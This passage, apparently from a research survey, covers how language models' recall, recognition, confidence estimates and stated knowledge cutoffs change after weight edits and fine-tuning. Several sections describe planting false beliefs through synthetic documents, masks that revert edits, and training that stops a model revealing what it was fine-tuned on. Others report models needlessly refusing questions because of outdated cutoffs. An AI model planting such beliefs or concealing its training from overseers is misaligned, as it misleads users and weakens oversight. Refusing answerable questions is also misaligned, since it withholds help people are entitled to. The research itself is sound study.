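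The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined gradually and leveled off. Recognition stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. This lasting recognition fits the traces of lost facts that O'Neill and colleagues found. Because models can recognize facts they can no longer produce, a test that shows a model the right answer will overstate how many questions it can answer by itself.

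### After a fact is replaced

To update the models, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and trained the models only on the rewritten sentences. The models switched to the new answer and almost completely stopped producing the old one. But when asked about each answer, they confirmed both the old and the new. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

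Davidson and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the training data. The rewritten sentences give the new answer without marking the old one as wrong, and fine-tuned models often fail to draw such conclusions on their own. Real updates have the same gap, since new information rarely comes with an explicit retraction of what it replaces.

The form of the question probably matters too. When a model produces an answer, the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so training that raises the new answer's probability lowers the old one's. When it judges proposed answers, it gives a separate yes or no to each, so its judgments of two answers can be inconsistent.

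The researchers asked questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check that the models hadn't started to accept the invented names everywhere. Accuracy on these questions barely changed. The researchers didn't ask about other invented drugs for the invented disease, because such questions have no well-defined answer. Those questions would have helped show how much of the acceptance comes from memory of the old fact and how much from a readiness to accept any made-up drug for a made-up disease.

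### Why a self-check misses the error

Suppose an update replaces Hoibalbali with another drug as the cure. An application has the model draft an answer, asks it whether the draft is true, and releases the draft if P(True) is above 0.8. Of 100 drafts, 92 name the new drug and 8 name the old one, perhaps because the user mentioned it. The model is in the multi-verse state, so it gives both answers a P(True) of 0.95.

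| Draft names | Drafts | P(True) | Agreement with fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Old drug | 8 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The application releases all 100 drafts, including the 8 wrong ones. P(True) has an AUC of 0.5 here, so no other threshold would help. Sampling fresh answers without the draft or the rest of the conversation would work as a check in this example, as the last column shows. This check relies on the answers the model produces, which the update did change.

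### Tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models had learned, so they chose facts that the web covers to different degrees. These were closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The models had to produce each fact, accept the true value and reject an altered one. They generally could neither produce nor recognize the facts with the least coverage, could only recognize those with more, and could do both for those with the most.

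The table shows averages over the three sets at low reasoning effort. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the recognition score a model would get if it recognized every fact it can produce and guessed on the rest.

| Model | Facts produced | True values accepted | False values rejected | Recognition | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 73% |
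| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

These averages are not evidence that the models recognize facts they can't produce. Davidson and colleagues report a wider gap between recognition and production in smaller models, but a model with no knowledge of the facts would have a 50-point gap from guessing alone. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap in the table, and its recognition is worse than chance.

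Some of the detailed results do show an advantage in recognition. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The average of the last two figures gives a recognition score of 84%, compared with the 75% expected if the model guessed whenever it couldn't produce the score. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, the model would accept only the right score in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2%, both in 10% and neither in 18%.

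The GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to produce some answers, more often for harder sets of facts, but none of the six models declined a recognition question. In one recorded response, a model accepted a set of lottery numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. An application that relies on abstention could therefore lose that signal if it rewords a question as a request for confirmation.

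More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of true values it accepted from 71% to 91%, but reduced the share of false ones it rejected from 54% to 43%. Asking another company's model to check the answer may also help less than expected. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false NBA score in 17% of cases, 2.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

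Of these tests, the one closest to an update uses the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the US. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song held a certain position in a certain week when it didn't. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This difference faded as the distance between the weeks grew to five.

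They interpret this as a remnant of the multi-verse state, but the models may just have learned the dates imprecisely. An old chart is still correct for its own week, so there was nothing to unlearn. Gemini 3 Flash confused a week with later ones about as often as with earlier ones, which suggests that it had learned the dates imprecisely. GPT-5.4 confused a week with earlier ones more often, as one would expect if old answers persist.

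### Old answers that come back

The self-check example assumed that the updated model sometimes gives the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found prompts that make models with edited weights do this. They put one of three texts before a prompt about the edited fact: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that mentions it. For example, after an edit changed the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the question was "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows how often Llama 3 8B then completed edited CounterFact statements with the old answer.

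| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Without the added text, at least 95% of the edits passed the usual test. The table doesn't show how often edited models return to the old answer in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already caused this in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. They didn't use PMET or AlphaEdit to select the prompts, so the high rates for those two methods suggest that prompts that bring back the old answer under one editing method often do so under others.

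The old answers come partly from a few late-layer attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, switching off the most important heads lowered the average probability of the old answer on these prompts from 57% to 36%. The probability of the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%, so the heads explain just part of the effect.

Someone can even undo an edit without knowing which fact it changed. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets a small share of the weights in an edited layer to zero. The mask made the old answer more probable than the new one again in 68 to 82% of unseen ROME edits and 70 to 78% of unseen MEMIT edits, depending on the model. The test facts covered the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask might work less well on other kinds of fact.

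Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress the old fact without erasing it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers focus on that signal. The old fact no longer reaches the output, although other parts of the network still encode it. When the researchers kept the mask active during editing, the success rate of ROME edits dropped from 98% to 38%.

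### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Richer training data can change a model's answers more thoroughly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tried to talk the model out of them. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that argued for the false fact, and the researchers used the most convincing one.
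- **AlphaEdit.** They broke the false story into single-sentence facts and edited these into the weights.
- **Synthetic documents.** A language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were invented events from before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

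AlphaEdit did poorly from the start, often implanting one aspect of the story but not the rest. Both prompting and synthetic documents made the model use most of the false facts in related tasks. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature in code for a smart oven.

The two methods produced different results when the model's answers were challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model gave up the false fact much more often, while the model trained on documents changed its answers only slightly. In another test, they asked the model to find what was false in a text that contained the implanted fact. The document-trained model usually missed it, except when the fact was among the least plausible. It also kept defending the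 fact through four rounds of argument with Claude, often citing details from the documents, whereas the prompted model often gave in.

Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, the researchers asked the model to examine its knowledge critically and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and the true version in at most 10% of cases.

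The absurd facts were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text stating it. As in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, the update changed the model's output without fully changing what it recognized as true. Asking the model to check its work could have caught this error because its original knowledge was correct, but after a real update, the same behavior would lead it to reject a correct new answer.

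### What can be detected from inside

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to test whether the model represented the implanted facts as true. They trained a probe on 200 true and false general statements, then applied it to the implanted facts and the facts they replaced. Whether the facts were implanted through prompting or synthetic documents, the probe classified most of them as true and the original ones as false, again with the exception of the most absurd facts.

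This looks inconsistent with the multi-verse state, in which models accept both answers. The training data may explain the difference. Davidson and colleagues used ten sentences per fact, with only the answer changed. The synthetic documents described the new fact's background and consequences at length, which gave the model many more reasons to reject the old one. The two studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

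For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, and trained probes to separate the false facts from the true ones. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but couldn't distinguish the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge. They missed all the invented events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

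A successful probe doesn't prove that the model represents the fact as false. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected that style.

Small edits to the weights leave more obvious signs. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) studies detectors that use a model's hidden states and output probabilities. Before editing, the probabilities for the facts to be edited and for other facts were almost identical. Afterward, the probabilities for the edited facts were higher. The signal depends on the editing method, since MEND also raised the probabilities of unedited facts. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.05 before editing and the new answers an average of 0.87 after ROME edits. They suggest that edits are detectable because they all rely on the same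 mechanism and so leave a common signature.

These detectors are separate programs that read the model's activations or probabilities. Their success shows that the model contains information about an edit, but not that the model can report it.

### What a model can report about its own update

Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes named the right topic, but they did so about as often when the researchers said the information was true. These models tended strongly to bring up the topic but showed no sign of knowing the fact was false.

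The researchers removed most of this tendency without weakening the implanted facts much. They mixed in ordinary web pages and put a special tag at the start of each document, which taught the models to bring up the topic mainly after the tag. With both changes, the models could hardly ever identify what they had been trained on. Asking whether they held any surprising beliefs still worked well, probably because of the documents' unusual vocabulary.

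Labeling the documents as false didn't prevent the update either. In one experiment, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. When researchers showed the model such a document in a prompt and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognized that it wasn't, but it apparently didn't use that ability when it learned from the same text.

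This matters for repairing the multi-verse state. An obvious remedy, which Davidson and colleagues didn't test, is to add sentences stating that the old answer is no longer correct. A direct correction next to the fact might work better than a general warning at the top of a document, but the labeling experiment is a reason to test it first.

A model can also keep reporting old limits on its knowledge after an update. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents to implant events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. Before this training, the model declined to answer questions about such events 50% of the time, saying they came after its knowledge cutoff. After training, it still declined 20% of the time for the same reason. The researchers mention the refusals only in a footnote and exclude them from their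 scores.

The training documents covered the event but not the change in the model's cutoff. Some of the remaining refusals may therefore concern facts the model had learned and could have given. In others, the model may have failed to recall the event and given its cutoff as the reason. Asking the same questions without mentioning a date would help tell these apart.

### Where models say their knowledge ends

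A model's stated cutoff is a claim about its own knowledge that further training can make outdated. Researchers can compare this claim with the date at which the model's knowledge actually fades. An early method, from *Dated Data* (2024), looks for the month in which a model starts to predict dated text less well. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for sudden drops in answer quality.

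Grok-4's stated training cutoff was November 2023, a year earlier than the date given by its developer, xAI. The model's answers were good until late 2024, and around that time its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. The model was therefore much better at declining individual questions it couldn't answer than at stating its cutoff. A refusal can depend on whether the model recalls the event, but the model has to learn its cutoff date as a separate fact.

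OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, although its answers didn't deteriorate until September 2023 and Pęzik and colleagues list its official cutoff as July 2024. September 2021 was the published cutoff of some earlier OpenAI models, so the model may have learned the date from text about them. It declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023, so it often tried to answer when it knew little.

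Sometimes a single date can't describe a model's knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4's answers get worse for material from February 2023 onward, and worse again from December 2024. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average score was 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model was later trained on a limited amount of newer material. If so, the January 2025 cutoff its developer states is correct for the newest data but misleading about the two years before it.

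*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's published cutoff may cover only its original training, while data on users' preferences, collected later, can add some newer information. Models can also be too cautious. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of knowledge about world events, Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even when asked about events before its reported cutoff.

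*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one test, the model only had to choose the right value from a list. In another, it also had to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". They measured accuracy on 1,340 facts that a model couldn't easily get right by repeating the previous month's value or always predicting unchanged interest rates.

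GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly, against about 27% expected by chance, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error for recent dates. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts dated up to early 2023.

Slocum and colleagues implanted their facts in this model. Its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of news events ended around October 2023. A refusal based on any one of these dates would be wrong for some subjects. None of the three studies asked the same model for its cutoff before and after a known update, so it remains unclear how much of the error comes from later training.

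Qian and colleagues showed that a model's claims can change while its knowledge stays the same. When they asked GPT-5 to predict each value as if the date were just before the month in question, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

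## Confidence estimators tested across a model's checkpoints

A direct test of whether self-knowledge survives an update requires comparing the same model before and after it learned something, using the same questions and measure of confidence. Some developers of open models make this possible by publishing checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Wang and colleagues used such checkpoints to test for persistent calibration, the requirement that confidence continue to match a model's knowledge as that knowledge changes, without new graded answers. An estimator may learn from graded answers of earlier checkpoints but must then work on later ones.

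### Questions whose answers changed

Measuring calibration on later checkpoints isn't enough to show that a confidence estimator tracks changes in a model's knowledge, because whether the model answers correctly stays the same for most questions. A model learns common facts early and usually keeps them, and it never learns many obscure ones. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues reused an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers as the confidence scores for later checkpoints on the same questions. The reused scores can't reflect anything the model has learned or lost since, but they still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85 on the later checkpoints.

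The researchers therefore built test sets called knowledge contrast sets. For a pair of checkpoints, the set contains only the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and the other answers wrongly. Copied confidence assigns the same number to the right and wrong answers to each question, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. An estimator that uses only a question's topic or difficulty also scores 0.5.

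These sets contain losses as well as gains. The open model Olmo 3 7B changed on 753 of 4,960 trivia questions between 40% and 100% of its pretraining, gaining the answers to 527 and losing the answers to 226.

Choosing questions in this way makes good confidence look bad. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly. On the questions where exactly one of them is right, each is right half the time, so a confidence of 0.8 would seem much too high. Wang and colleagues correct for this by asking how likely it is that a given checkpoint is the one that is right:

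normalized p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

If the checkpoints have confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that only the first is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives normalized confidences of 0.73 and 0.27.

The formula treats the two checkpoints as independent, although one developed from the other. This doesn't seem to affect the conclusions. The researchers got the same pattern of results with a normalization fitted to the test data, and normalizing never changes which of the two answers to a question has the higher confidence.

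### Three sources of confidence

The experiments used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Marin 8B, another open model. For Olmo 3, the researchers trained the estimators on checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining and tested them on checkpoints from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they used the first three published checkpoints for training and the last three for testing. TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy each supplied about 5,000 questions for training and 5,000 for testing. A third set, BioASQ, has 2,719 biomedical questions, used only for testing.

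They compared three sources of confidence:

- **Repeated sampling.** Instead of sampling at random, they searched for ten highly probable answers, merged those with the same meaning, and used the total probability of the leading group. This needs no training.
- **An estimator trained on early checkpoints.** They trained a small LoRA addition that makes the model rate a proposed answer from 0 to 9, then attached it to the later checkpoints.
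- **An estimator trained on the tested checkpoints.** This works the same way, but it needs graded answers from the updated model, so it breaks the requirement. It serves as a benchmark for what the other two might achieve.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the AUC on all questions and the second is the AUC on changed questions. The last column shows the AUC on changed questions for a rule that always gives the later checkpoint more confidence.

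| Model and questions | Repeated sampling | Trained on early checkpoints | Trained on tested checkpoints | Always favor the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 / 0.733 | 0.880 / 0.748 | 0.890 / 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 / 0.823 | 0.834 / 0.806 | 0.901 / 0.840 | 0.783 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 / 0.808 | 0.860 / 0.688 | 0.898 / 0.827 | 0.712 |
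| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 / 0.741 | 0.871 / 0.821 | 0.888 / 0.855 | 0.633 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 / 0.760 | 0.834 / 0.759 | 0.890 / 0.825 | 0.735 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 / 0.754 | 0.860 / 0.757 | 0.894 / 0.840 | 0.653 |

For Marin on Jeopardy, repeated sampling scores about the same as the benchmark across all questions (0.886 against 0.890) but well below it on the changed ones (0.760 against 0.825). A developer who tested only on the full set would miss this gap.

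Rescaling the confidence doesn't close the gap. The researchers used graded answers from the early checkpoints to fit a correction to the confidence scores from repeated sampling. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, this cut the ECE on all questions from 0.069 to below 0.02, but the AUC on changed questions rose only from 0.733 to 0.734.

The last column shows that some of the scores on changed questions are close to or below the score from always favoring the later checkpoint. Models usually improve during training, so the later checkpoint is more often right. For Marin on TriviaQA, this rule gives an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.806 for the estimator trained on early checkpoints. For Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA, that estimator did worse than the rule.

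### Judges that know the answer

Contrast sets show whether an estimator relies on a question's difficulty, but not whether it recognizes the right answer. Someone with an answer key could score perfectly on contrast sets without any information about the model.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by having an early checkpoint assess the later checkpoints' answers. Repeated sampling from the tested checkpoint had a higher AUC on changed questions than this outdated judge in five of six comparisons. The estimator trained on early checkpoints did so in only three of six. With Marin on Jeopardy, that estimator scored 0.759 when run on the checkpoint that had given the answer and 0.843 when run on the old one, exceeding even the benchmark's 0.825. The researchers suggest that different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes. An old checkpoint that got a question wrong may still rate the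 right answer as more plausible than another checkpoint's wrong one.

A separate model can also be used to estimate confidence in the answers. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used this method because GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time. They ranked GPT-4's answers using the probabilities of other, often weaker models, which worked better than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of 12 sets of questions.

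In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models to predict whether an answer is right. They then tested this judge on Qwen3-32B, a larger model that wasn't among the eight. The judge was better calibrated than Qwen3-32B's own P(True), with an ECE of 0.029 compared with 0.074. They found that the judge uses the type of question, its own knowledge of the subject and the way the model phrases its answer.

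Wang and colleagues tested a version of this judge on the changed questions, showing it only the question and the proposed answer. With Olmo 3 7B it did about as well as the benchmark, with an AUC of 0.808 against 0.795 on TriviaQA and 0.849 against 0.855 on Jeopardy. On TriviaQA it did much worse than the benchmark with the two more accurate models, scoring 0.704 against 0.840 for Marin and 0.727 against 0.827 for Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3-8B, the model inside the judge, also got more of those models' changed questions wrong. The researchers conclude that a fixed outside judge can't keep up with a model that keeps improving.

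Another cause of this shortfall is that the judge can't identify which checkpoint gave an answer, so it can't score higher by favoring the later one. Wang and colleagues also report a balanced score that counts gained and lost facts equally. This score can be converted into the share of changed questions on which the right answer has the higher confidence, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model and questions | Repeated sampling | Trained on early checkpoints | Trained on tested checkpoints | Outside judge |
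|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 65% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 63% | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 68% | 64% | 69% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 67% | 74% | 75% | 76% |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 67% | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 66% | 70% | 74% | 69% |

By this measure the outside judge still trails the benchmark on the two more accurate models, but by only 2 to 6 points, and it is slightly better than repeated sampling in most rows. More worryingly, every method does poorly. Even an estimator trained on the tested checkpoints gives the wrong answer at least as much confidence as the right one on a quarter to a third of the changed questions.

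### Training on several checkpoints

An estimator trained on one checkpoint may learn signals that exist only in that checkpoint. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a single estimator on several checkpoints. The results above come from this version.

The gain over training on one early checkpoint was largest for Marin, where the AUC on changed questions rose from 0.642 to 0.806 on TriviaQA and from 0.562 to 0.759 on Jeopardy. For Olmo 3 32B, it rose by 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.029 on Jeopardy. For Olmo 3 7B, it didn't improve on TriviaQA.

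However, Marin's gain on TriviaQA is misleading. The balanced share was 61% with either kind of training, so the estimator had mainly learned to give later checkpoints more confidence overall. This is useful because later checkpoints are right more often, but it doesn't help identify which facts the model gained or lost. The balanced share did improve on Jeopardy, from 62% to 70%.

Training one estimator on all the tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B also improved the benchmark results. Its AUC on changed trivia questions was 0.795, compared with 0.778 when each checkpoint had its own estimator. This could be because the shared estimator is trained on more graded answers or because it has to work with several sets of weights. The researchers tested the two explanations separately and mostly credit the variety of weights. The evidence for this is thin, because on Jeopardy the extra answers alone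 gave the same balanced score as the full method.

Training the estimator on two possible answers to each question also helped. An estimator trained on only one may learn to associate each question with the early checkpoint's answer and make little use of the answer it is supposed to rate.

### Many estimators fit one checkpoint

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the many ways an estimator can predict correctness on a single checkpoint. It can use the topic, the difficulty, the form of the answer or some internal signal of the model's knowledge of the fact. All of these may work equally well on the checkpoint the estimator was trained on, but only the internal signal would adjust when the model's knowledge changes. Ordinary training does not favor that signal over the others.

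To test this, they trained estimators on different checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and applied them to others, both forward and backward in time. These are AUCs on all TriviaQA questions:

| Estimator trained at | Tested at 10% of pretraining | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pretraining | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 100% of pretraining | 0.671 | 0.885 |

The two estimators are almost equally good at the end of pretraining, but one is much worse on the early checkpoint, so they must work differently. The researchers suggest that a model keeps most of the internal features it develops and adds new ones. An estimator trained early can only use features that already exist, and these tend to last. One trained late may depend on features that the early checkpoint doesn't have. This fits their finding that ten estimators trained on the same checkpoint with different random seeds produced internal states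 that varied more at later checkpoints.

The estimator works better on later checkpoints than on earlier ones, which is convenient because developers need it to work on future versions. But the forward result is weaker evidence than it looks. Copying an early checkpoint's confidence already gives an AUC of about 0.83 for this model, so much of the 0.870 could come from questions that stayed easy or hard. The backward result is more informative, because an estimator that judged difficulty from the question's text alone would have worked about as well in both directions.

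In another experiment, they trained one estimator on two checkpoints, with correct grades for the earlier one and random grades for the later one. Its AUC generally fell sharply on the later checkpoint but held up on the earlier one. An estimator can therefore work well on one checkpoint and fail on the next. But this one was trained to fail, and it may have learned to recognize which checkpoint it was attached to. A stronger test would be to train many estimators in the ordinary way on one checkpoint and measure how much they differ on questions that change later.

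Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) got mixed results on forward transfer in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They trained probes to predict Olmo 3 7B's success on exam questions, math and programming. A small network that reads the model's states layer by layer had an AUC of 0.764 on the checkpoint it was trained on, taken after 200,000 training steps, and 0.751 on the last checkpoint. A LoRA probe's AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.568. The LoRA estimators of Wang and colleagues held up much better, possibly because they express confidence through the model's own output layer. In Wang and colleagues' early experiments, a separately trained confidence output worked much less well when carried over to later checkpoints.

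Liu and colleagues also damaged one checkpoint with random noise, which shows what can happen when a model loses knowledge. The model's average success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the rate predicted by the probe fell only from 52% to 46%. The probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before, with its AUC falling from 0.789 to 0.760, but it now overestimated the model's success rate by 16 percentage points.

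*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models are often better calibrated early in a training run and become overconfident later. Its method penalizes the model for moving away from its early predictions. This is sensible if the model has become more confident without learning anything. But if the model has since learned a fact, its early doubt about that fact is out of date, and the method could keep its confidence too low.

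### Biomedical questions and other kinds of update

The benchmark's advantage largely disappeared when the researchers trained the estimators on TriviaQA or Jeopardy and tested them on biomedical questions from BioASQ. On the changed questions, estimators trained on the tested checkpoints had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.69 and beat those trained on early checkpoints in only three of six comparisons. Repeated sampling scored between 0.60 and 0.69. It involves no training that could fail to transfer, so these questions were probably harder for any method to assess.

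This matters because updates often introduce a new subject. A company that adds medical knowledge to its model may have graded answers only for the subjects the model already covered. The outside judge has a similar weakness. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on exam questions and tested it on TriviaQA, its AUC was still 0.896, but its ECE was 0.105. Refitting the scale with 5% of the new dataset reduced the ECE to 0.031, but that requires the new labels that persistent calibration is supposed to avoid.

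The updates in these experiments also differ from most updates to deployed models, because pretraining adds knowledge gradually over trillions of tokens. Editing a model might make it produce a new answer without creating the internal signals that normally accompany a known fact. An estimator that works across pretraining checkpoints could therefore fail on an edited fact.

All the questions had short factual answers. The researchers also didn't test asking models to state their confidence as a percentage without training them to do so, because models that have only been pretrained do this poorly. The results therefore don't show how the percentages a chatbot gives its users would change after an update.

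### Privileged access to one's own correctness

If an outside judge can tell whether a model is right as well as the model itself can, the model may have no special information about its own correctness. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the criterion that a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model with the same external information.

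Xiao and colleagues found little sign that a model has special access to what it knows. They trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. When the models also saw the answer, Qwen was better at assessing both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the material.

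However, two models usually get the same questions right and wrong, just as two checkpoints do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. A probe on Llama's internal states can therefore predict Qwen's success mostly by predicting Llama's. To remove this effect, they trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

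On the full sets, a probe on the model's own states was generally no better than the best probe on another model's states. On the questions where the models disagreed, it was better for all three models on all three factual sets, but it had no advantage in math. This may be because success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized, while any model can estimate the difficulty of a math problem from its text. The advantage was absent in the first layers and grew in later ones, which also suggests that it comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact.

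Probes on a model's own states had only a small advantage over outside probes. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the comparison, the advantage for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers. They also report each advantage as a share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On TriviaQA, the two figures together imply an AUC of only about 0.53 for Gemma's probe on its own states, 0.50 for Llama's and 0.57 for Qwen's. The models seem to have some private information about what they know, but these probes were hardly better than guessing on the questions where that information matters most. Kadavath and colleagues also found a real but small difference when they compared two models.

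Much of what such a probe detects is the model's familiarity with a topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75% of their advantage over guessing. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a predictor can learn which subjects a model is weak in and so fail to recognize when the model knows a fact in one of them. After an update, such a predictor would be slow to recognize new knowledge in a subject where the model used to do badly.

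A probe can also pick up the model's own judgment of its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected right answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. The usual kind of correctness probe often scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones. Even probes fitted only to correctness labels did this in all eight tests where a probe fitted on math questions was applied to questions about film actors, or the reverse. Lu selected cases in which the model misjudged itself, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But it is a risk for models in the multi-verse state, because a probe that follows the model's judgment will give high scores to both the old and the new answer.

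Research on whether models can predict their own behavior is also divided. *Looking Inward* (2024) found evidence that models can learn facts about themselves that their training data doesn't reveal, though they struggled to predict long outputs. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, or how they choose their outputs. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the combined answers of other models predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answer did. These studies concern behavior in general, so they don't settle whether a model has special access to its factual knowledge.

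Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that a test can easily overstate such access. An earlier study asked models to classify the internal strength of a remembered fact relative to a false one in the prompt, such as Paris versus Rome as the capital of France. Llama 3 70B chose the correct category out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier reached 50% using only representations of the words "France" and "Rome" from before the model had processed them.

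Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. Calibration can persist without that representation, because a confidence threshold would work with any signal that rises when the model learns a fact and falls when it loses one, whether or not the model represents the signal as knowledge about itself.

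## Training a model's self-reports to keep up with its changes

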